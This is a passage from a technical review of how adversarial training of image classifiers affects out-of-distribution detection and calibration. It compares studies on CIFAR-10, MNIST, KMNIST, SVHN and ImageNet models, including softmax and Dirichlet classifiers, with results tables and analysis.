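Ledda and colleagues measured underconfidence with a signed version of the expected calibration error. Positive values mean underconfidence, according to their description and the calibration curves, although the printed formula has the opposite sign. The values are 0.09 to 0.11 for the low-entropy group and 0.27 to 0.32 for the high-entropy group. Fourteen of the 15 CIFAR-10 models have positive values, in line with the RobustBench calibration results, and so do seven of eight robust ImageNet models.

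The general direction fits the theorem, but the differences between models don't fit its formula well. In the formula, underconfidence grows with β, so the models whose outputs an attacker can move furthest should be the most underconfident. Ledda and colleagues measured something close to this movement, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attack could produce for an image. The gap was 0.82 for the Engstrom model, whose underconfidence was only 0.09. The most underconfident model, a ResNet-18 by Addepalli, had an underconfidence of 0.39 and a gap of 0.34, the smallest gap of any model for which Ledda and colleagues consider the attack reliable.

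This isn't a direct test, because β measures a change in probability, while the gap measures a change in entropy. An attack may also change a network's probabilities less when they are already nearly even. The training recipes differ in their losses, data and architectures, and these differences may affect entropy more than the mechanism in the proof does.

### Better detection of objects than of digits

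For the OOD test, Ledda and colleagues combined the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 OOD images. These were either MNIST digits (far-OOD) or images from ten CIFAR-100 classes chosen for their visual similarity to the CIFAR-10 classes (near-OOD).

They tested six Wide ResNets from their collection. In the table, the first number after "WRN" is the number of layers, and the second is how many times wider the network is than a basic ResNet. The Wang models come from a 2023 paper on generated training images, not from Wang and Xiao.

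| Model | Network | Accuracy | Underconfidence | AUROC, unseen classes | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | WRN-28-10 | 93.69% | 0.15 | 0.840 | 0.943 |
| Gowal | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 0.09 | 0.830 | 0.777 |
| Rebuffi | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 0.19 | 0.818 | 0.724 |
| Wang (small) | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 0.29 | 0.823 | 0.668 |
| Wang (large) | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 0.27 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Cui | WRN-28-10 | 92.16% | 0.32 | 0.816 | 0.602 |

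With 800 OOD images, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01. The models are therefore hard to tell apart on the unseen classes, where their AUROCs differ by at most 0.024, but on MNIST they differ by up to 0.341. Five of the six models did worse on MNIST than on the unseen classes, by 0.053 to 0.214, and the Xu model did better.

The digit results are also weak by other measures. One image in eleven was OOD, so a random score would have an AUPR of 0.091 with OOD images as the positive class. On MNIST, the Cui model's AUPR was 0.104, barely above random, while the Xu model's was 0.614.

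### Standard classifiers on MNIST

The experiment included no standard-trained network, so any comparison has to use results from a different setup. Wang and Xiao tested three standard-trained ResNet-18 networks from the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, scoring each image by its top class probability (MSP). The average AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST (standard deviation 0.019 across the three networks) and 0.872 on CIFAR-100 (0.004). The networks detected digits better than unfamiliar objects, as Zhang and colleagues expected when they put MNIST in the far group.

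*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports the same MSP average on MNIST, but its three networks appear to be the same ones, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. It also reports MNIST AUROCs of 0.942 for the largest logit, 0.943 for the energy score (which combines all the logits), and only 0.637 for GradNorm. The choice of score can therefore matter a lot, but entropy should usually behave much more like MSP than like GradNorm.

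The networks also differ. Three of the six robust models are WRN-28-10s. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a standard WRN-28-10 had an MSP AUROC of 0.939 on SVHN's house numbers, against 0.915 for Wang and Xiao's ResNet-18 networks. This suggests that architecture has only a modest effect, though the comparison doesn't cover MNIST. The two setups may also have converted MNIST's small grey digits to CIFAR-10 format in different ways.

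Five of the robust models scored 0.15 to 0.32 below the average of the three standard networks on MNIST. This gap is many times the variation among those three, and much larger than the effect architecture seems to have on SVHN. Song and colleagues compared a standard and a robust version of one network, using ODIN as the detector, and also found a large loss on MNIST. Adversarial training is therefore the most likely cause of most of the gap, although the robust models' training recipes also include other changes.

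The comparison is less informative for the unseen classes. The robust models scored 0.03 to 0.06 lower than the standard networks did on CIFAR-100, but the standard networks were tested on all hundred classes and the robust models on only the ten that Ledda and colleagues selected. Those ten may be harder to detect, so a standard network might have scored just as low on them.

The poor results on MNIST don't extend to all far-OOD images, since other robust networks did much better on SVHN's house numbers. Robust networks also did poorly in some tests on uniform noise, so their confidence may be least reliable on images that don't resemble photographs.

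### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Ledda and colleagues suggest that the models do worse on digits because entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More training wouldn't settle whether a smudged character is a 5 or an S, but someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous could learn to. A digit is unknown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, while an object from an unseen class may share features with the known classes, as a helicopter does with an airplane.

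The standard networks' results count against this explanation. These networks use the same kind of output and were trained on the same ten classes, so if softmax scores couldn't reflect unfamiliarity, they too should do worse on digits than on objects. Wang and Xiao found the opposite with MSP. They also tested GEN, a score based on generalised entropy, whose AUROC averaged 0.882 on the two near-OOD sets and 0.914 on the four far-OOD sets. The Xu model is a second counterexample, since it is robust and Ledda and colleagues scored it by entropy like the others.

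Shared features could also have the opposite effect. A helicopter that looks partly like an airplane and partly like a bird might get high entropy, but one that looks only like an airplane might get very low entropy. Unless the explanation includes a reason to expect one case more often than the other, it doesn't predict that unseen objects will be easier to detect than digits.

Part of the explanation may still be right, because the features of Song and colleagues' robust network contained information about unfamiliarity that its confidence did not reflect. A standard network's probabilities reflect more of this information, so the explanation needs to include how adversarial training changes those probabilities.

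The entropy distributions suggest another explanation. Adversarial training may raise entropy on familiar photographs and on unseen objects that resemble them, but have less effect on digits because they are far from the training data. The unseen objects would then keep their place in the ranking, while the digits would rank lower, among the familiar photographs. For example, if the entropies of familiar images are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.8, a digit with an entropy of 1.4 exceeds only two-thirds of them. In a network where most familiar images have entropies near 0.1, a digit with the same entropy would exceed nearly all of them.

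The AUROC values mostly fit this account. More underconfident models tend to have lower AUROC on MNIST, with a rank correlation of −0.89 across the six models. Underconfidence made little difference on the unseen classes, where the Cui model, with an underconfidence of 0.32, scored 0.816 and the Gowal model, with 0.09, scored 0.830. But the correlation is weak evidence, because it covers only six models and was found after looking at the data. Histograms of the digits' entropies would be a better test.

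### Differences between the robust models

Network size seems to matter little. The two Wang models come from the same paper and differ mainly in size, and on MNIST the smaller had an AUROC of 0.668 and the larger 0.651. Scores varied much more among the three WRN-28-10 networks, which share an architecture but were trained with different recipes. The Cui model scored 0.602, the small Wang model 0.668 and the Xu model 0.943.

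The Xu model's score is less than one standard deviation above the standard models' average of 0.926, so adversarial training doesn't always ruin detection of digits. Accuracy can't be the main reason for its score. The Xu model is the most accurate of the six, but the large Wang model is only 0.44 percentage points less accurate and scored 0.29 lower. Low underconfidence isn't enough for a high score either, since the Gowal model is less underconfident and scored 0.17 lower.

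The training method is the most obvious remaining explanation for the preserved detection. Xu and colleagues designed their method around how the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, moves during training. But no one has shown that this preserved detection. The result comes from a single trained network, and even the three standard networks, which were trained the same way, varied more on MNIST than on any other OOD set in the benchmark. Retraining the Xu model with several random seeds, alongside a plain adversarially trained network of the same type, would show whether the method was responsible.

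On the unseen classes, the model had the highest AUROC but also the worst FPR95, at 0.695, compared with 0.513 to 0.602 for the others. An operator who needed a 95% true positive rate might prefer a model with a slightly lower AUROC.

### Detection under attack

Ledda and colleagues also lowered the entropy of the OOD images to make them look familiar, and left the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. (The caption of their results table names the opposite attack, but their description and the falling AUROCs show that they used this one.) The table gives AUROC before and after an attack with a limit of 8/255.

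| Model | Unseen classes | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | 0.840 → 0.348 | 0.943 → 0.914 |
| Gowal | 0.830 → 0.676 | 0.777 → 0.745 |
| Rebuffi | 0.818 → 0.642 | 0.724 → 0.635 |
| Wang (small) | 0.823 → 0.655 | 0.668 → 0.599 |
| Wang (large) | 0.836 → 0.674 | 0.651 → 0.589 |
| Cui | 0.816 → 0.651 | 0.602 → 0.541 |

Every AUROC fell, but most stayed above 0.5. Ledda and colleagues cite their earlier finding that, in networks without adversarial training, even a small perturbation can push an OOD image's entropy below that of every familiar image, which gives an AUROC of 0. The robust models are harder to fool, although an attacker who also raised the entropy of familiar images would lower the AUROCs further.

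The attack hurt detection of unseen objects more than detection of digits in all six models, so the advantage of objects over digits shrank in the four models with the lowest AUROC on MNIST and reversed in the Gowal model. The larger drop for objects fits the idea of shared features, since an object that already resembles a known class may need only a small change for the model to classify it confidently as that class, while a digit would need a much larger one.

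Ledda and colleagues single out the Gowal and Xu models as especially sensitive on the unseen classes, but the AUROC values support this only for the Xu model. The Gowal model's AUROC fell by 0.154, the least of the six, while the Xu model's fell by 0.492. Even at half the perturbation limit, the Xu model's AUROC fell to 0.587, and at the full limit attacked objects tended to have lower entropy than real CIFAR-10 photographs.

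The Xu model's entropy on familiar images was also the easiest to change, with an average gap of 0.92 between the highest and lowest values an attack could produce. But a larger gap doesn't always mean a larger loss of AUROC. The gap was 0.555 for the Gowal model and 0.347 for the Cui model, yet the Gowal model lost slightly less AUROC on both OOD sets. A given change in entropy changes the ranking of images more when their entropies are close together.

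A model's accuracy on attacked images also does not reliably predict how well it ranks attacked objects from unseen classes. On RobustBench, the Xu and Gowal models had similar accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images (63.9% and 66.1%), but one was much worse than the other at this ranking.

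## Dirichlet classifiers tested on KMNIST and SVHN

A softmax classifier can give the same evenly divided probabilities to an image that fits several known classes and to one that fits none. Dirichlet classifiers are meant to distinguish the two cases. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four types of Dirichlet classifier, with and without adversarial training, on KMNIST's Japanese characters and SVHN's house numbers. Adversarial training made little difference to detection of KMNIST under small attacks. On SVHN, it changed three types only modestly, but the fourth then tended to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

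### A distribution over class probabilities

Instead of K probabilities, a Dirichlet classifier outputs K positive numbers, α_1 to α_K. They define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every possible set of class probabilities a density:

density(p) = Γ(α_0) / [Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)] × p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and α_0 is the sum of all the α values. The expected probability of class k is α_k/α_0. The sum α_0, called the precision, controls how tightly the distribution clusters around those expected probabilities.

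A Dirichlet classifier is a small change from a softmax classifier. Malinin and Gales (2019) point out in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that if a network sets α_k = exp(z_k), its expected probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. The precision depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The precision isn't guaranteed to be low on unfamiliar images, so the network has to be trained to make it low.

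### Differential entropy

Predictive entropy depends only on the expected probabilities. Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution itself is:

h = Σ ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(α_0) − Σ (α_k − 1)[ψ(α_k) − ψ(α_0)]

where the sums run over the classes and ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. It is highest when every α_k is 1, which makes all sets of probabilities equally plausible. Because it is the entropy of a density, it can be negative. With ten classes its maximum is about −12.8, so its values can't be compared with predictive entropies.

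The table compares three outputs of a three-class network. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of probabilities drawn from the distribution, so it corresponds to the disagreement between networks in an ensemble.

| Output (α_1, α_2, α_3) | Meaning | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1 | Clearly the first class | 0.11 | 0.008 | −7.25 |
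| 100, 100, 100 | An even mixture of known classes | 1.10 | 0.003 | −4.52 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Unfamiliar | 1.10 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Predictive entropy can't distinguish the mixture from the unfamiliar image, but differential entropy and mutual information can. However, differential entropy doesn't measure only unfamiliarity, because it is higher for the mixture than for the clear image even though the mixture has the higher precision.

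### Four types of network

Kopetzki and colleagues compared four ways of training a network to produce useful α values:

- PriorNet trains on outlier images as well as familiar ones, and learns to give the outliers a flat distribution. The outliers were Fashion-MNIST for the digit classifier and CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training images fill the part of feature space around an image, and gives higher α values where they are dense.
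- DDNet learns to reproduce the spread of predictions in an ensemble of five ordinary networks.
- EvNet minimises the expected squared error between the correct label and probabilities drawn from the distribution.

The digit classifiers were small convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers used the deeper VGG16. Each result is an average over five training runs. The OOD score was differential entropy, and the attacks used projected gradient descent to raise this score on familiar images or lower it on unfamiliar ones. The attack sizes, from 0.1 to 4.0, must be L2 limits, because an L-infinity limit of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, yet the networks still classified about 90% of digits correctly at that size.

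### Reading the AUPR scores

The main measure was AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which can't be compared with the AUROC values in other studies. For example, EvNet's AUPR on unattacked KMNIST images was 69.0%, but its AUROC was 0.812.

The AUPR scores for KMNIST and SVHN aren't directly comparable with each other either. If a share π of the test images belongs to the positive class, a completely backwards ranking still has an AUPR of

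1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The lowest scores in the tables are 30.7% for KMNIST and 15.4% for SVHN, which match this formula for π = 0.50 and π = 0.28. CIFAR-10 makes up 28% of the images when its full test set is combined with SVHN's. The CIFAR-10 images were therefore probably the positive class, although Kopetzki and colleagues describe the labels the other way round. A random score would then get about 50% on KMNIST and 28% on SVHN.

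### Results with and without adversarial training

With standard training and no attack, PriorNet and DDNet were almost perfect on KMNIST, and PostNet was close behind. On SVHN, PriorNet was by far the weakest. The table gives AUPR in percent. After the unattacked scores, each cell shows standard training first and adversarial training second, both under an attack that lowers the differential entropy of the OOD images.

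| OOD set | Network | Standard, unattacked | Attack of 0.1 | Attack of 1.0 | Attack of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | PostNet | 94.5 | 93.1 → 94.8 | 62.2 → 58.7 | 48.8 → 41.2 |
| KMNIST | PriorNet | 99.6 | 99.4 → 99.7 | 94.6 → 90.7 | 73.9 → 37.3 |
| KMNIST | DDNet | 99.3 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 96.7 → 96.2 | 73.8 → 75.7 |
| KMNIST | EvNet | 69.0 | 55.8 → 66.3 | 36.2 → 46.7 | 34.4 → 33.3 |
| SVHN | PostNet | 81.8 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 21.8 → 19.4 | 18.1 → 16.1 |
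| SVHN | PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.7 → 17.1 | 16.5 → 15.8 | 15.4 → 15.7 |
| SVHN | DDNet | 82.8 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 15.6 → 17.9 | 15.4 → 15.4 |
| SVHN | EvNet | 80.3 | 58.2 → 55.8 | 28.0 → 21.5 | 21.0 → 22.5 |

Kopetzki and colleagues don't report the adversarially trained networks' AUPR without an attack, which matters most for judging clean detection. Their AUPR under the smallest attack is a rough lower limit, because a successful attack can only reduce the score. On KMNIST, the adversarially trained networks scored about as well under this attack as the standard ones did without one, so adversarial training probably did little harm to clean detection there. But PriorNet and DDNet already scored above 99%, so it could hardly have improved them.

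Under large attacks in the KMNIST test, adversarial training lowered PriorNet's score from 73.9% to 37.3% when the attacker altered the characters, but raised it from 32.0% to 62.6% when the attacker altered the digits. An attacker who can choose which images to alter could pick the kind that leaves the model with the lower score.

PriorNet's SVHN score of 17.1% is well below the random value, so its ranking was mostly backwards, and probably was before the attack too. Increasing the attack from 0.1 to 4.0 lowered the score by only another 1.4 points, whereas the standard PriorNet's ranking worsened steadily as the attack grew.

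Kopetzki and colleagues also tried training on images altered to change the differential entropy instead of the classification loss. PriorNet again scored 17.1% on SVHN under the smallest attack. DDNet did better than before, scoring 79.6% compared with 72.0% for standard training. The final version of *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) describes the overall effect of adversarial training as minor and reports larger gains from a method based on median smoothing.

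### Little robustness gained on CIFAR-10

The small effect may simply mean that adversarial training didn't work very well. Under an attack of 0.5 on the classifier, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, it changed accuracy as follows:

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| PriorNet | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| DDNet | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| EvNet | 11.5% | 14.6% |

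Except for the digit version of PriorNet, no network gained more than about three percentage points, so the other networks' results are little help in judging how detection changes when a classifier becomes substantially more robust. The digit PriorNet's accuracy under an attack of 4.0 rose from 4.8% to 79.5%, and its detection under large attacks changed more than that of any other digit network.

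Training also seems to have been unstable. The adversarially trained EvNet classified 80.3% of digits correctly under an attack of 0.1 but 98.3% under an attack of 0.2. A larger attack can't do less damage to the same network if the search is thorough, so each attack size probably had its own set of trained networks. The 80.3% could be the average of four runs at about 98% and one failed run at about 10%. Differences of a few points between the detection scores are therefore weak evidence.

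### A test on noisy images

Another experiment by Kopetzki and colleagues comes closer to a clean comparison because it involved no attack at test time. It used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the majority decision. A large enough majority guarantees that no change to the image below a certain L2 size can reverse the decision. The team set each network's threshold to put as many validation images as possible on the correct side.

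The table shows the percentage of images with a correct and guaranteed decision, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each cell gives the result for standard training first, then for adversarial training on the classification loss.

| Network | MNIST accepted | KMNIST rejected | CIFAR-10 accepted | SVHN rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 93.2 → 94.4 | 98.4 → 97.2 | 23.6 → 22.2 | 99.3 → 99.4 |
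| PriorNet | 97.0 → 97.0 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 83.2 → 99.8 | 3.7 → 0.0 |
| DDNet | 90.6 → 82.6 | 97.8 → 99.6 | 63.7 → 49.0 | 27.9 → 45.4 |
| EvNet | 95.0 → 96.8 | 77.3 → 58.7 | 53.2 → 29.4 | 54.9 → 96.6 |

The average of the MNIST and KMNIST figures hardly changed for PostNet and PriorNet, but fell by about 3 points for DDNet and 8 for EvNet. Adversarial training thus did not clearly help on KMNIST here, and it somewhat hurt EvNet.

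The SVHN figures are much less useful because noise had largely ruined detection even without adversarial training. The standard networks averaged only 43% to 62% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where a detector that accepted every image would average 50%. Noise also damaged classification, so the standard networks gave a correct and guaranteed class label to only 32% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images. Training on noisy images helped much more than adversarial training did. After it, PostNet accepted 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images and rejected 93.4% of SVHN images, though this is partly because the training matched the test.

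### Why scores were high on KMNIST and low on SVHN

Under the smallest attack, the adversarially trained PriorNet scored 99.7% on KMNIST and 17.1% on SVHN, a gap of 83 points. The standard PriorNet already had a gap of 59 points under the same attack, so most of the gap did not come from adversarial training. Part of the 59 points comes from the measure, which depends on the share of positive images and would give a random score 22 points more on KMNIST than on SVHN. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, but without an attack the standard PriorNet's AUROC was still much higher on KMNIST (0.998) than on SVHN (0.624).

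SVHN isn't always hard for a prior network to detect. Malinin and Gales trained theirs on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, also using CIFAR-100 as outliers, and got an AUROC of 0.982 on SVHN. They used mutual information as the score, but Kopetzki and colleagues' PriorNet did poorly with other scores too, including an AUROC of 0.456 when inputs were ranked by precision. Its training or architecture was probably at fault. Adversarial training therefore made a poor detector worse, which is weak evidence about how it would affect a good one.

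EvNet's results also seem to depend on how it was trained. Its AUROC on KMNIST was 0.812 with differential entropy but only 0.359 with precision. This means it tended to give the unfamiliar characters a higher precision than the digits, the opposite of what a Dirichlet classifier should do. In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) got much better results with the same type of network, accepting 95.4% of MNIST digits and only 3.2% of KMNIST characters.

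The effect of an attack also depends on the dataset. An attack of size 0.1 on the OOD images reduced the standard DDNet's AUPR by 0.2 points on KMNIST and by 10.8 on SVHN. An attack of a given size evidently does much more damage on colour photographs than on digits and characters, so KMNIST is a poor guide to how well a detector will withstand attacks on photographs.

### Prior networks trained with adversarial examples

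Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to assign high confidence to the correct class even when an image has been altered. Malinin and Gales instead trained prior networks to choose the correct class for altered images but with high uncertainty.

This required a different loss. A prior network is trained to match its output to a target Dirichlet distribution, and earlier versions minimised the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the output covers the target. If similar images are labelled A and B equally often, the combined target has one peak at each class. Covering both peaks gives the output a low precision, as if the image were unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales reversed the divergence, which in effect averages the target α values. With three classes and targets of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1), the average is (51, 51, 1), a precise distribution centred between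 A and B. On CIFAR-10, the change cut the classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%. AUROC on SVHN rose only from 0.978 to 0.982, well within the variation between runs.

For adversarial training, they used altered images in place of outliers. In their example settings, the target α for an unaltered image was 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. For an altered image, the correct class's target was 2 and the others' were still 1. With ten classes, the expected probability of the correct class is 0.92 on the unaltered image and 0.18 on the altered one, where it is still the most probable class.

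They tested whether an attacker who knew the detector could change the predicted class without being detected. Their measure combined successful attacks with detection errors, with 0.5 as the worst possible value. After 1,000 attack steps on CIFAR-10, it was 0.25 for the prior network and 0.5 for the others, including an adversarially trained softmax network whose predictive entropy no longer distinguished attacked images from natural ones. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

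In these tests, the images to be detected were altered photographs of known classes. Malinin and Gales measured SVHN detection only for Prior Networks without adversarial training, so their results don't show whether adversarial training helps detect unseen classes. A network trained to give uncertain predictions on slightly altered images might not do so on images as different as house numbers.

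### Softmax classifiers and KMNIST

No published study appears to score adversarially trained softmax classifiers by predictive entropy on KMNIST. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) uses predictive entropy and MNIST, but it tests a Bayesian network, with letters from notMNIST as the out-of-distribution images. An attack that raised the entropy of the digits made the network almost useless for detecting the letters.

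Barker and colleagues compared ways of adjusting Dirichlet classifiers on KMNIST and SVHN, but did not compare adversarial training. With no adjustment, an evidential network accepted 20.9% of attacked images in the KMNIST test and 20.0% in the SVHN test. Kopetzki and colleagues' smoothing method reduced these shares to 15.0% and 3.3%. Barker and colleagues' own method, which lowers the Dirichlet parameters (α) when slightly transformed copies of an image give conflicting outputs, reduced them to 3.0% and 1.3%. However, the network then also accepted fewer familiar images, particularly on CIFAR-10, where acceptance fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

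The evidence for KMNIST is thin. It comes mainly from one study of Dirichlet networks, two of which already detected the characters as out-of-distribution almost perfectly before adversarial training. The study scored the networks by differential entropy, which can rank images differently from a softmax classifier's predictive entropy.

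## ImageNet classifiers trained at increasing perturbation sizes

In most of the comparisons on digits and CIFAR-10, the robust and standard networks differed in more than adversarial training, and few studies varied its strength. Krumpl and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on ImageNet, comparing 56 networks with the same thousand classes and the same architecture, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50. Fifteen of the networks form a series with increasing perturbation sizes, starting with a control at zero. If adversarial training itself harms detection, the harm should grow with the perturbation size.

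### Detectors and test images

None of the 56 networks had any training aimed at OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues combined each one with 21 detectors that work on a finished network, and tested the combinations on eight OOD sets in four categories:

- Near: SSB-Hard and NINCO, which show objects outside ImageNet's classes.
- Far: iNaturalist, the Describable Textures Dataset and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.
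- Extreme: MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.
- Synthetic: artificial images meant to expose particular weaknesses, such as the output of a failing sensor.

Some of the detectors have adjustable settings that are usually tuned for standard networks, so the researchers retuned them for each network using held-out ID and OOD images. This makes the comparison fair to the robust networks, although an operator might have no OOD images to tune with. The test images were unaltered, so the results cover only clean detection.

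### Results at each perturbation size

The table gives the results for the fifteen networks from Krumpl and colleagues' supplement. All values are percentages, so an AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all detectors and OOD sets, and ECE is the expected calibration error on ImageNet.

| Perturbation size | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
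| 0 (control) | 75.9 | 88.9 | 42.3 | 3.5 |
| L2, 0.01 | 75.7 | 88.5 | 44.4 | 3.0 |
| L2, 0.03 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 45.0 | 2.8 |
| L2, 0.05 | 75.6 | 88.9 | 43.0 | 2.7 |
| L2, 0.1 | 74.9 | 88.5 | 44.5 | 2.2 |
| L2, 0.25 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 47.0 | 1.8 |
| L2, 0.5 | 73.2 | 87.5 | 48.1 | 1.6 |
| L2, 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 | 51.6 | 3.4 |
| L2, 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 | 65.7 | 9.1 |
| L2, 5 | 56.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 12.7 |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 73.8 | 87.3 | 48.4 | 1.2 |
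| L-infinity, 1/255 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 53.0 | 2.8 |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9 | 80.3 | 65.5 | 8.9 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 13.3 |

No perturbation size improves average detection. The smallest L2 sizes hardly affect AUROC, which varies between 88.4 and 88.9 without a trend. From an L2 size of 0.25 upwards, AUROC falls at every step. In the L-infinity series, it falls from the start.

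Each row describes a single trained network, so the table can't show how much AUROC varies between training runs. The standard deviations that Krumpl and colleagues report beside the averages, about 10 points, measure the spread over detectors and OOD sets, not over training runs. AUROC varies by about half a point across the smallest perturbations, and a separately trained standard ResNet-50 scored 89.1 against the control's 88.9, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The losses of 2.9 points at an L2 size of 1 and 14.5 points at a size of 5 are far larger than these differences.

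L2 perturbation sizes aren't directly comparable between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images are larger. The ImageNet networks take 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, which is 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 0.5 shifts each value by about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet. The small loss in AUROC at 0.5 in this series therefore doesn't show that adversarial training does little harm to out-of-distribution detection in the usual CIFAR-10 models. At the usual limit for ImageNet, an L-infinity size of 4/255, average AUROC was 8.6 points below the control.

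### L2 and L-infinity networks at equal accuracy

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that L-infinity models detected out-of-distribution inputs worse than standard models, while L2 models did about as well as standard ones. On ImageNet, detection gets worse in both the L-infinity and L2 series as the perturbation size increases. Because each series covers a range of sizes, we can also compare L-infinity and L2 models at the same accuracy, which gives some idea of whether the type of perturbation limit matters apart from its strength.

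Linear interpolation between neighbouring L2 networks estimates the AUROC of an L2 network at any accuracy in the range. The L-infinity networks fall below this line by about 0.5 points at 0.5/255, 1.0 at 1/255, 1.5 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 4/255. The network trained at 8/255 is less accurate than any in the L2 series, so its gap of about 2.5 points comes from extending the line.

Strength, measured by lost accuracy, therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the two limits. The remaining gap is small, and half a point is within the noise, but it has the same sign all five times, so L-infinity training may harm detection slightly more for the same loss of accuracy. Matching the networks by resistance to some attack, instead of by accuracy, could give a different answer.

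### Better calibration with worse detection

Calibration error follows a different pattern from the table's other columns. It drops from 3.5% to 1.6% as the L2 perturbation size rises from 0 to 0.5, then climbs to 12.7% at a size of 5. The best-calibrated of the fifteen networks, trained at an L-infinity size of 0.5/255, has an AUROC 1.6 points below the control's.

ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Most likely, the control is somewhat overconfident, mild adversarial training lowers confidence to about the right level, and stronger training makes networks underconfident. This fits Ledda and colleagues' finding that seven of eight robust ImageNet models were underconfident. If this explanation is right, someone who judged these networks by calibration alone would recommend mild adversarial training and get slightly worse OOD detection.

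The rank correlation between AUROC and ECE across detectors and OOD categories was −0.33 for the adversarially trained networks and close to zero for the other groups of networks. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that calibration is a poor predictor of detection performance.

### Entropy, MSP and GEN

Predictive entropy is not one of the 21 detectors. The closest are the top probability (MSP) and GEN, a score based on generalised entropy. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines GEN as

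GEN = Σ p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

where the sum runs over the M most probable classes and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A high value suggests an OOD image. Krumpl and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10 and of M from 10 to 1,000 for each network.

With a small γ, GEN gives unlikely classes much more weight than entropy does. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.79 to the GEN sum, and a class with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.50. The same classes add 0.095 and 0.007 to the entropy. So although GEN is related to entropy, it can rank images quite differently.

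MSP may be the better stand-in. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks in six ways and compared entropy with MSP for detecting CIFAR-100 and SVHN images. Entropy had the higher AUROC in all twelve comparisons, but by only 0.15 to 0.54 points. None of those networks was adversarially trained, and the two scores could disagree more on ImageNet, because entropy can vary much more among images with the same MSP when there are a thousand classes instead of ten. At an MSP of 0.5, the maximum entropy is 1.79 with ten classes and 4.15 with a thousand.

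Most of the networks less accurate than the standard network are adversarially trained. In Krumpl and colleagues' plots, MSP and GEN are among the detectors whose AUROC rises most steeply with accuracy in this range, while AUROC rises only modestly for detectors based on distances between features. As adversarial training grew stronger and accuracy fell, MSP and GEN therefore probably lost more AUROC than the 21-detector average in the table. Entropy probably did too, since it uses the same output probabilities.

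### How much falling accuracy can explain

The strongest networks in the series misclassify over 40% of ImageNet test images, and it is possible to work out how much AUROC this costs. Each pair in an AUROC calculation contains one ID image, so the pairs fall into two groups, according to whether the network classified that image correctly. This gives

AUROC = a × AUROC_correct + (1 − a) × AUROC_wrong

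where a is the accuracy, AUROC_correct compares OOD images with correctly classified ID images, and AUROC_wrong compares them with misclassified ones.

Krumpl and colleagues report that MSP averages 90.7 for AUROC_correct and 67.7 for AUROC_wrong across all 56 networks. Suppose these two values stayed fixed while accuracy fell from the control's 75.9% to the 56.2% of the network trained at an L2 size of 5. MSP's overall AUROC would fall by about 4.5 points, from 85.2 to 80.6, simply because more ID images were misclassified. This is only an illustration, since a robust network's own two values will differ from averages that include every kind of training.

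The same calculation gives a smaller loss for the average detector. The gap between AUROC_correct and AUROC_wrong averages roughly 10 points across all detectors, so the fall in accuracy would lower AUROC by about 2 points, compared with an observed loss of 14.5.

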